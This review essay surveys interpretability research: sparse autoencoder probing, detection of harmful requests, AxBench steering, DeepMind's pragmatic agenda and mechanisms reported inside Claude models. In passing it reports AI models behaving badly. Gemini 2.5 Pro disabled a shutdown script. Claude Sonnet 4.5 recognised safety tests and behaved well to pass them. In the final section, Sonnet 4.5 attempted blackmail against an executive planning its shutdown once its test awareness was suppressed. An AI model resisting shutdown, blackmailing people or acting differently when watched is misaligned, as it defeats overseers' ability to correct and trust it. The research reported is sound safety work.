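If a sparse autoencoder separates the concepts a model uses, it should help with tasks outside interpretability, such as spotting dangerous requests. Anyone can score these tasks without knowing the model's true features. In 2025, three research groups compared autoencoders with simpler methods on such tasks.

### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* because it has practical uses and they expected autoencoders to help with it. Suppose the bank's team has labels for only twenty applications. An ordinary probe weighs thousands of activation numbers and may rely on a pattern that appears in those twenty by chance. A probe that can use only a few meaningful dictionary items should be less likely to make that mistake.

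The researchers collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet is happy. They took activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They trained ordinary probes on these activations using five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to small neural networks. For the autoencoder probes, they picked the 16 or 128 items whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and fitted a logistic regression only to those items. They scored every probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

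The main comparison simulates a practitioner who can't see the test data, so she tries every method she has and uses the one that scores best on a separate validation set. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether she gets a better test score when autoencoder probes are among her options. An extra option can lower her score. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while the autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, she will pick the autoencoder probe and lose 0.02.

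| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 balanced examples) | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight loss on average |
| Scarce data | Training examples, from 2 to 1,024 | No average gain |
| Imbalance | Share of "yes" texts, from 5 to 95 per cent | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Share of training labels flipped, up to half | No average gain |
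| Changed texts | Translations, altered names and harder examples, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data would have misled the practitioner, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

A feature that seems clean can fail when the texts change. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for the texts that had produced it, but the feature represented an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

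A team at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such a result could arise. The Anthropic team had used each item's highest activation across the text, rather than its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the autoencoder probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the autoencoder probes' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of their apparent wins had depended on the weaker baseline.

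They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of the project, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. The rise in reconstruction scores over the same period is therefore weak evidence that an engineer should switch to a newer autoencoder.

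Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is only a proxy for the usefulness of sparse autoencoders. Even a dictionary of a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on models trained to play board games, where researchers know the true features.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had put a lot of work into autoencoders and wanted to know whether it was producing useful results. They chose a single task with an obvious use, detecting from a model's activations that a user is asking for help with something harmful. They reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that simpler methods didn't.

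The researchers trained probes on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources. Some harmful requests carried a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying, and the test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The researchers also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones. For example, a prompt that quotes a request for bomb-making instructions and asks only how many words it contains should count as harmless.

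Smith and colleagues expected ordinary linear probes to do better on familiar data and autoencoder probes to do better on data from new sources. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new sources. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted it and did well on fresh examples from the same sources, but did distinctly worse on the new sources. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

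Part of the problem was that the autoencoders discarded relevant information. When the researchers trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, the score fell by only 0.0018 on new examples from familiar sources, but by 0.048 on examples from new sources, about 27 times as much. A reconstruction error small enough to be harmless under familiar conditions can therefore still hurt performance under new ones.

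The linear probe scored 0.999, which left an autoencoder almost no room to do better. Smith and colleagues had said they would have counted a close second as encouraging, so the size of the gap between the methods is the informative result. They could not tell why the autoencoders fell short. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, the autoencoders may have missed a concept that was there, or the few chosen items may have picked up chance patterns in the training data.

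They concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability, speculated that the field had over-invested in them, and moved most of their own effort elsewhere. Their reasons included negative results from other groups and faults found in the autoencoders themselves. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that probing does not test what autoencoders are meant to do. Even if an autoencoder decomposed a model's activations perfectly, he argued, a probe that used a few of its items might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He read the experiment as a test of whether classifiers that rely on few concepts generalise better, which is a question about interpretability in general. He therefore thought that if autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary ones, people should think less of the whole field, not only of autoencoders.

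One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent matters in its own right, so if linear probes can do it and autoencoders can't, that counts against autoencoders on practical grounds, whatever the reason. He also thought a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. Another commenter doubted this inference because the model might use a concept that differs slightly from the one people used to label the data. An autoencoder that found the model's version would then do worse than a probe trained on the human version, even though the model's version is what a scientist wants to know. She thought a fairer test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse.

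### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and control. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from existing descriptions of autoencoder items, so every concept had an item that was supposed to represent it. The rival methods learned each concept from 144 short examples, half of which contained it. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, for less than $0.00006 each.

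The simplest alternative is difference in means. It averages the activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. If the averages are (2, 5) with the concept and (2, 1) without it, the direction for the concept is (0, 4). The researchers detected the concept by measuring how strongly new activations pointed in that direction, and used the same direction for steering.

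For steering, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which penalises any weak part heavily. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the total 0. A method can't win by making the model shout "Golden Gate Bridge" in reply to everything. This table averages the four layers.

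| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the researchers' own new method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, item with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, item chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
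| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Prompting the model to mention the concept scored more than five times as high as steering it with an autoencoder. The gap was wider in the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and the autoencoders still scored between 0.14 and 0.19.

Much of the autoencoders' problem seems to have been in the descriptions. When the researchers ignored them and chose the feature that best separated the labelled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoders, so detection scores were a poor guide to choosing a steering method.

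The detection test may favour the trained methods. GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts that contained a concept, but the Gemma models wrote those that didn't, so a trained detector could partly have learned to distinguish the models' writing. Wu and colleagues made this less useful by adding harder test examples, in which GPT-4o mini used related words in a different sense. Still, a method that only counted words scored 0.914, so vocabulary was enough to get most of the answers right.

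In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that autoencoders had done poorly at steering because of bad descriptions, so they used labels written by people instead. Users of the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, the researchers looked for an item that was active through much of the text in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. They discarded rare tags and items that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the best 50 pairs of item and tag, and ran the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B. On tags from several of the sites, steering with these items came close to the score that AxBench had reported for LoRA. It still did worse than prompting.

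This shows that some autoencoder items steer much better than AxBench suggested, but the comparison with LoRA is loose. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used other concepts and layers. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than on the original descriptions, so the tags were probably easier, and LoRA might have improved on them too. Selection also helped, since the items their procedure picked steered better than random ones even under the old descriptions. AxBench measured how well an arbitrary item does what its description says, whereas the new result concerns the best items that people can find with labelled data. Anyone who has such data could also compute a difference in means.

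Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that an item has the effect its label describes. This defence makes sense for the scientist, but AxBench was built to answer the engineer's question, and the engineer has no reason to handicap the method that works best.

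### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all three contests, the researchers named the concept first and then asked each method to detect it or act on it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that this explains the poor results. When a concept is known in advance, people can label examples of it and train a method on them. They can't do this for a concept nobody has thought of, but an autoencoder's dictionary gives them a list of candidates to read. An auditor might look through it for unexpected properties that bias a model's decisions, and a medical researcher for ones that predict patients' health.

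In the DeepMind project, for example, Smith and colleagues looked at which autoencoder features best separated harmful from harmless requests, and found that one of the strongest responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests included questions, since the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could score well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the autoencoders with an ordinary probe. Removing them helped the ordinary probe too, so the published comparison doesn't count what the autoencoders contributed to its performance.

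Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, one of the autoencoder features that best separated the two responded mainly to full stops, which worked because ChatGPT's texts more often ended with one. Another feature seemed to recognise ungrammatical sentences, but its output often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences that people had marked as grammatical or not. Many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. When the researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, the majority verdict contradicted CoLA's label on 25 per cent of them.

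On those mislabelled sentences, the single item beat the autoencoder probe with 128 items, which in turn beat logistic regression by a wide margin. This seems to show that the item had captured grammar itself, while logistic regression had copied the labellers' mistakes. But all three did about equally well over the whole set of corrected labels, so the item must have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences that the labellers got right.

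The researchers then checked whether simpler methods could have found the same flaws. They listed the sentences that logistic regression classified as ungrammatical but that were officially labeled grammatical, and most were ungrammatical. When they ran the ordinary probe for machine-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation. They concluded that autoencoders had no special advantage here either.

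That conclusion is less secure than their probing result, because they had first used the autoencoder to find the grammar and punctuation problems. Someone who already knows that punctuation is the problem will recognise it in the output of almost any method, but might not have noticed it without a hint. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would ever have caught the question marks with linear probes alone, though they thought it plausible given more time. A fair test would give equally skilled people datasets with unknown flaws, let only half the people use an autoencoder, and compare what they found. Auditing games do something similar with behaviours planted in models.

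Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering the unexpected. He is more interested in cases where people know what they want to remove but can't collect data that isolates it. In one of his own experiments, a classifier that inferred people's professions from their biographies had come to rely on gender, because the two were perfectly correlated in its training data. His team read descriptions of the autoencoder features the classifier used and removed those about gender. They did this without any examples that broke the correlation, which a probe or a difference in means would have needed. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects the method to help where deleting a list of words wouldn't work.

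### What DeepMind's team concluded

By December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability researchers had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as their main aim and adopted what they call a pragmatic approach. They had spent much of 2024 improving how well autoencoders reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. In hindsight they thought this had taught them little, and that they had learned more from the contest over harmful requests. Nobody expected a perfect reconstruction, but it was unclear how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

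Under the new approach, a project starts from a larger goal, called a North Star, such as being able to tell whether a future system is deceiving its users. Since nobody can work on that future system yet, the researchers choose a proxy task that they can score on current models. To test a proxy, they imagine succeeding at it and ask whether that would make them more confident that they had moved closer to the larger goal. At the bank, the regulator's goal is to catch unlawful discrimination that nobody anticipated. Building a probe that flags applications containing the words "maternity leave" fails the test, because a text search can do that and the probe would still miss the unanticipated cases. Exposing a bias that a colleague has hidden in the model would pass more easily.

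They then advise trying the simplest methods first, even those that don't look inside the model. In one of their investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished a series of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, in which it appeared confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they added an instruction that shutdown took precedence over everything else, the model always complied. They stopped there because the experiment had confirmed their explanation. Another group later found that some OpenAI models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not carry over to other models.

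The last part of the method is a time limit. A researcher may follow her curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, but must then show that what she found makes a difference on some proxy task. If she can't, she may extend the deadline once.

A tested prediction about what an intervention on a mechanism will do can serve as the proxy task in place of an engineering job, as long as understanding the mechanism would serve the larger goal. The scientist at the bank could therefore work on a proxy task without building a better classifier. Baselines matter mainly for new methods, such as a new way to steer a model, which has to be compared with prompting. A claim about how the loan model reads dates has to be compared with rival explanations instead.

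The team also allows a researcher doing exploratory work to choose her proxy task after seeing her results. This is risky for the same reason as choosing a measure of faithfulness afterwards. With enough tasks to choose from, almost any finding will help with one. Making a prediction about data she has not yet examined would protect her from this.

Their most prominent success is the steering that Anthropic used to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. The team notes that autoencoders did no better in that work than ordinary steering vectors, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for abstract concepts. It still regards autoencoders as a powerful tool for discovery. They had helped researchers find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model.

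### Judging work by the actions it supports

A broader group of researchers, mostly from universities, made a related proposal in May 2026. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* calls work actionable if its findings guide decisions that serve a purpose outside interpretability and that people would not otherwise have made. The second condition makes the definition strict. If the bank's engineer would have added her extra sentence of instructions anyway, discovering the employment-gap circuit did not guide her, even if it later explained why the sentence worked.

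Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies what to do. It ranges from a vague hope that the work "could inform safety research" to a procedure that somebody else could carry out. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. These statements about the invented loan model show how the dimensions differ.

| Statement | Concreteness | Validation |
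|---|---|---|
| "Our circuit may help to make lending fairer." | Low | Low |
| "Removing component 7 should halve the penalty for employment gaps." | High | Low |
| "Removing component 7 halved the penalty on 5,000 new applications and changed no other decisions." | High | High |

The paper puts the indirect-object circuit in the first category, as groundwork that others built on. Its examples of the last category include methods for editing facts in language models, and concepts extracted from a chess program and then learned by human players. Under its criteria, a method should also beat standard baselines such as prompting and finetuning, keep working when conditions change, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

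Few papers reach this standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer, although they had presumably been written to fit the theme. The proposal attributes this to incentives, since journals and conferences accept papers for new methods without asking for an application, and reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering.

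DeepMind's rule is more lenient on one point. A correct prediction about a model's internals can be a successful proxy task under that rule, but the other scheme counts it as validation only if it leads to something of value beyond interpretability. The scientist at the bank could therefore satisfy DeepMind's rule and still score zero under the other scheme.

### Gamed proxies and unplanned discoveries

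One objection to both proposals is that people who optimise a proxy may lose sight of what it stands for, a problem known as Goodhart's law. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could get a perfect score on a test made of such cases and still miss every careful deception. The contests above had milder versions of the problem. A method that counted words could have done well in AxBench's detection ranking, and a probe with a perfect score on CoLA's official labels would have learned many labelling errors.

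The team proposes that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxy and replace it when it stops tracking the larger goal. This works only if somebody can notice that it has stopped. In AxBench, a crude baseline revealed the weakness, and in CoLA an unexpected disagreement revealed it. When the goal is to detect deception by a more capable system, the proxy might fail without any sign until too late. Reconstruction error has the same problem, however, and the team's experience suggests that its weakness took longer to expose.

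Other critics argue that important discoveries come from curiosity and can't be planned by starting from their uses. They say Newton could not have known what a theory of mechanics would be good for before he had one, and a two-week deadline for results on a practical task would not have helped him. The team concedes that this may be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs. They don't want such work to stop, but they think it attracts more people than its value justifies because researchers enjoy it. They therefore think the next person to choose a project should lean towards practical work. They intend the time limit as a point at which to decide whether to continue, and they accept longer limits where experiments are slow.

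A case from *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* supports the critics' point. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described the MLP layers of a transformer as a memory that stores facts under keys. Their work recommended no action, so it would have scored low on both dimensions, but later researchers used the idea to edit the facts that models state. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* calls such exploratory work imperative. We can't tell from this example how much exploratory work to support, because nobody has counted the ideas from the same years that proved to be of no use. The pragmatic researchers' evidence is similarly incomplete. They report an impression that their approach is working, but they don't compare projects run with and without proxy tasks.

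The dispute with ambitious researchers is partly about how useful incomplete understanding is. DeepMind's team thinks that interpretability's successes have come from the few clear structures in a network, and that researchers have made little progress on the many small, untidy rules that also affect its behaviour. The team is willing to leave those rules alone, even though the hidden failures that worry ambitious researchers may lie there. Marks takes the pragmatic side on this question because he suspects that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He grants that people who hoped autoencoders would lead to an exhaustive account of a model's features have good reason to be disappointed.

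### Whether a chosen task brings the definition back

Sceptics can still object that measuring progress this way requires agreeing on a goal. Choosing harmful requests as the task means deciding, at least for the experiment, that interpretability is for catching misuse. DeepMind's team would probably agree, since its method starts by naming the larger goal.

But a practical task needs a much narrower goal than the field-wide aim that the sceptical argument requires. The result on 113 datasets is relevant to any reader who wants a good classifier, and it means the same to her whether she thinks interpretability is for science, regulation or safety. A reader who doesn't want a classifier can accept the numbers and still ignore the result.

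Naming the goal also makes disagreements more specific. Smith and Marks accept the same scores but disagree about whether a perfect autoencoder would have beaten the other methods. Researchers could investigate that by running the same comparison on a model whose features they know, as Kantamneni and colleagues proposed, whereas no experiment could have settled whether the loan model "is interpretable".

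The drawback is that results on separate tasks don't combine into an overall judgment of the field. In AxBench, the linear probe beat the autoencoders at detection but lost to them at steering, so ranking them overall would require deciding how much each task matters.

Even if predictions count as proxy tasks, measuring progress still requires a goal. DeepMind's researchers would reject the study of the loan model's semicolon neuron, although all the study's predictions came true, because it serves none of their larger goals. The same study would be progress for a scientist whose goal is to learn how the model reads punctuation.

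## Mechanisms reported inside Claude models

Anyone can download GPT-2 small or Gemma-2 and repeat most of the experiments described so far. Anthropic sells access to its Claude language models but doesn't publish their weights, so outside researchers can't do the same with Claude. Anthropic's researchers ran the main experiments behind three prominent claims: that one Claude model plans its rhymes, that steering another made a safety test informative again, and that Claude models keep the ideas they reason with in a shared workspace.

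### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time. To finish a rhyming couplet, it could improvise a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does, expecting it to improvise.

Since single neurons are hard to interpret, they built a substitute, or replacement model. It keeps Haiku's attention layers but replaces the neurons in the MLP layers with 30 million learned features, only a few of which are active at once. The component that supplies these features, a cross-layer transcoder, is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The substitute doesn't reproduce Haiku perfectly, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction:

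Haiku's real activation = activation rebuilt from features + error

The researchers also copy Haiku's attention patterns for that prompt and hold them fixed. They then calculate how strongly each active feature promotes or suppresses others, discard the weak links and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", as well as a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

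The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers have to test it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". In these tests, the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that features before that layer respond as the graph predicts. Checking those features can't show that the graph is wrong, so the researchers give most weight to changes in Haiku's output.

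In the main example, Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem, the likely last word changed. As a control, they made the same change at other positions, and it had no effect at any of them. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the earlier word "like" to a transition that suited "habit", so the planned word had influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

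Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. This figure measures how reliably an injection can impose an ending, not how often Haiku plans one. After a first line ending in "light", for instance, injecting "green" produced a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the plan. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, including those that weren't poems. They describe their published cases as successes and a biased sample.

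Whether the result generalises depends partly on what counts as planning. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict definition, under which a model plans only if the same representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a representation of "accountant" would have to cause both that word and the "an" before it. Haiku's change from "like" meets this definition for one couplet. The models tested in that paper often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

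Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the mechanism in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched the activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. Probes alone would have suggested planning in almost all the models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits similar to Haiku's in other language models. However, steering experiments on open models of up to 30 billion parameters mostly locate the plan at the last word of the first line, not at the line break.

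The evidence still supports the claim that Haiku sometimes represents a rhyme word before starting the line, and that this representation affects both the ending and the words leading up to it. For the scientist this is a real finding, and it contradicted what the researchers expected. It doesn't show how often Haiku writes verse this way, or whether language models in general do.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

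Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct its developers don't want. According to DeepMind's interpretability team, the measured rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. The score was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

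If the model's recognition that it was being tested kept the rate down, suppressing that recognition should raise it. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. DeepMind's team treats this as a case of interpretability researchers partly repairing an evaluation that had stopped working.

The percentages before and after steering don't show how much of the rise came from the lost recognition. Some of it may reflect general damage, which a control with random vectors of the same length would measure. If random vectors raised the rate to 1 per cent, about 7 of the 8 points would be due to the specific direction, but if they raised it to 6 per cent, only about 2 would be.

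Even with an ideal control, 8 per cent would not be the rate to expect in ordinary use. Safety tests put a model in unusual situations, and steering had only partly removed its recognition that the scene was artificial. A model that can't recognise an artificial scene may also behave differently from an unimpaired model in a real situation.

A regulator could still use the result, because it gives her a reason to doubt a score that looked like a pass. For this she needs only the direction of the change, provided random vectors have a smaller effect. The result is progress in the sense of a new practical ability. To judge how large an advance it is, an engineer would want to compare it with the obvious alternative, writing tests that the model can't tell from real work.

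### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They claimed that a small part of Claude's activations does the jobs that global workspace theory, from neuroscience, assigns to a workspace in the brain. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in separate unconscious processes, and people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of those processes at once through this workspace. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

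They find this part with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It starts from the same kind of calculation as a saliency map, a gradient, but asks how a small change inside the model would affect what the model says later. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is an activation at that layer and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that the model itself uses to choose its output, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

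Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose pushing an activation slightly in one direction changes the later score for "rabbit" by 0.3 in one prompt and 0.1 in another, and the score for "carrot" by 0.4 and −0.4. The averages are 0.2 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "rabbit".

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

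### Five predictions and their tests

The lens selects directions that affect what the model says, so the model's ability to report on them is unsurprising. The workspace hypothesis makes four further predictions that could have failed. The model should be able to call up the contents of the J-space on request, reason with them, and use the same item for many purposes, but routine processing should not need them.

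| Prediction | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Have the model think of something, such as a sport, then swap in another | New item among the top five answers in 59% of trials | 5% when swapping only the part outside the J-space |
| Control | Tell the model to think of citrus fruit while it copies a sentence | Concept appears in a substantial share of trials | Almost none without the instruction |
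| Reasoning | Swap the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions | Answer changes as predicted in 61% | 28% when swapping only the part outside the J-space |
| Many uses | Swap France for China, for example, across several kinds of question | Right new answer in 76 of 192 trials | 101 of 192 at double strength |
| Routine processing | Swap Spanish for French while the model handles a Spanish passage | It names the language as French | It continues the passage in Spanish |

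The comparisons in the first and third rows are the strongest evidence. In the first experiment, the part of a concept's representation outside the J-space carried about 93 per cent of the representation's variation, but swapping that part had little effect. In the reasoning experiment, the 28 per cent effect fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed, so most of that effect also passed through the J-space.

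Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, but this might have happened only because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping "8" for "6" directly. The animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than the number swap, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has.

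The method also gave a second example of planning in verse. Sonnet 4.5 followed a line ending in "night" with one ending in "coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme again influenced an earlier word. This result adds convergent validity to the finding in Haiku because the lens doesn't use a transcoder, although the same company obtained both results.

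The other predictions have weaker support. Fewer than half of the swaps across different uses succeeded at normal strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present, and number words did worst. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens may have the wrong directions for them. Either may be true, but because both explanations are available, a failed swap hardly counts against the hypothesis.

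The prediction about routine processing has a similar weakness. The researchers note that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it. The prediction is informative only when someone classifies the tasks beforehand, as with continuing a text and naming its language.

With the ten strongest J-space directions suppressed at each position, Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Suppression also reduced its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems was much more robust to suppression when it could write out its working. These results are less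 clear-cut than Anthropic's public summary, which says Claude loses "its higher-order cognitive functions" while simple recall and fluent speech don't involve the J-space.

### Replies to the workspace claim

At Anthropic's invitation, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache responded with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory, and they call the discovery a landmark. In their first draft, they objected that the researchers had not demonstrated ignition, the sudden, all-or-none way in which information enters the workspace in the human brain. They proposed presenting stimuli of graded strength to see whether the J-space responded at a threshold.

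Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment of this kind. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a numerical mixture of two countries and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is better evidence than most of the earlier tests provided, because the theory's developers had asked for this result before they saw it. But the activation as a whole switched almost as sharply as the J-space. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence of where the model settles on an interpretation than of a separate workspace responsible for it.

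In a reply for the non-profit Eleos AI Research, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long divide the claim into three of increasing strength. The first is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. The second is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters it and what it affects. The third adds the structure that the neuroscientific theory describes, in which a workspace connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them. Butlin and his co-authors consider the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. The third lacks evidence of modules, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Butlin and his co-authors also point out that the lens picks out directions with wide effects on output, so we should partly expect these directions to have wide effects inside the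 model.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models have something like a working memory for intermediate steps. He had already suspected this, and he considers the comparison with a brain's workspace the least interesting part. He and two colleagues also tried to reproduce the results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

| Experiment on Qwen | Outcome |
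|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Calling up a concept on instruction | Moderate success |
| Changing an answer's meaning across languages | Reproduced |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning in verse | Not reproduced |
| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Not reproduced |

Nanda regards the core claims as replicated. The fourth row is less favourable than it looks, because it repeats the check that ruled out the uninteresting explanation in Claude. If swapping Paris for another capital works better than swapping France for another country, swapping countries may work only because the two directions overlap. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy, and he attributes the last two failures to possible mistakes or to Qwen being a weaker model.

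The weakest claim by Butlin and his co-authors therefore still stands, and it is a substantial scientific finding. A small part of the activations, which researchers can locate easily, has much of the causal influence on how the model does tasks that require steps it doesn't write out. Whether to call this part a "global workspace" depends on how much of the theory the name implies.

### Blackmail without the word "fictional"

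The lens also allowed a second test of what happens when Sonnet 4.5 stops recognising that it is being tested. In one scenario, the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens, including "scenario", "mock" and "simulation", and ran six versions of one scenario 30 times each.

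| | Unaltered | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that it is being tested | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

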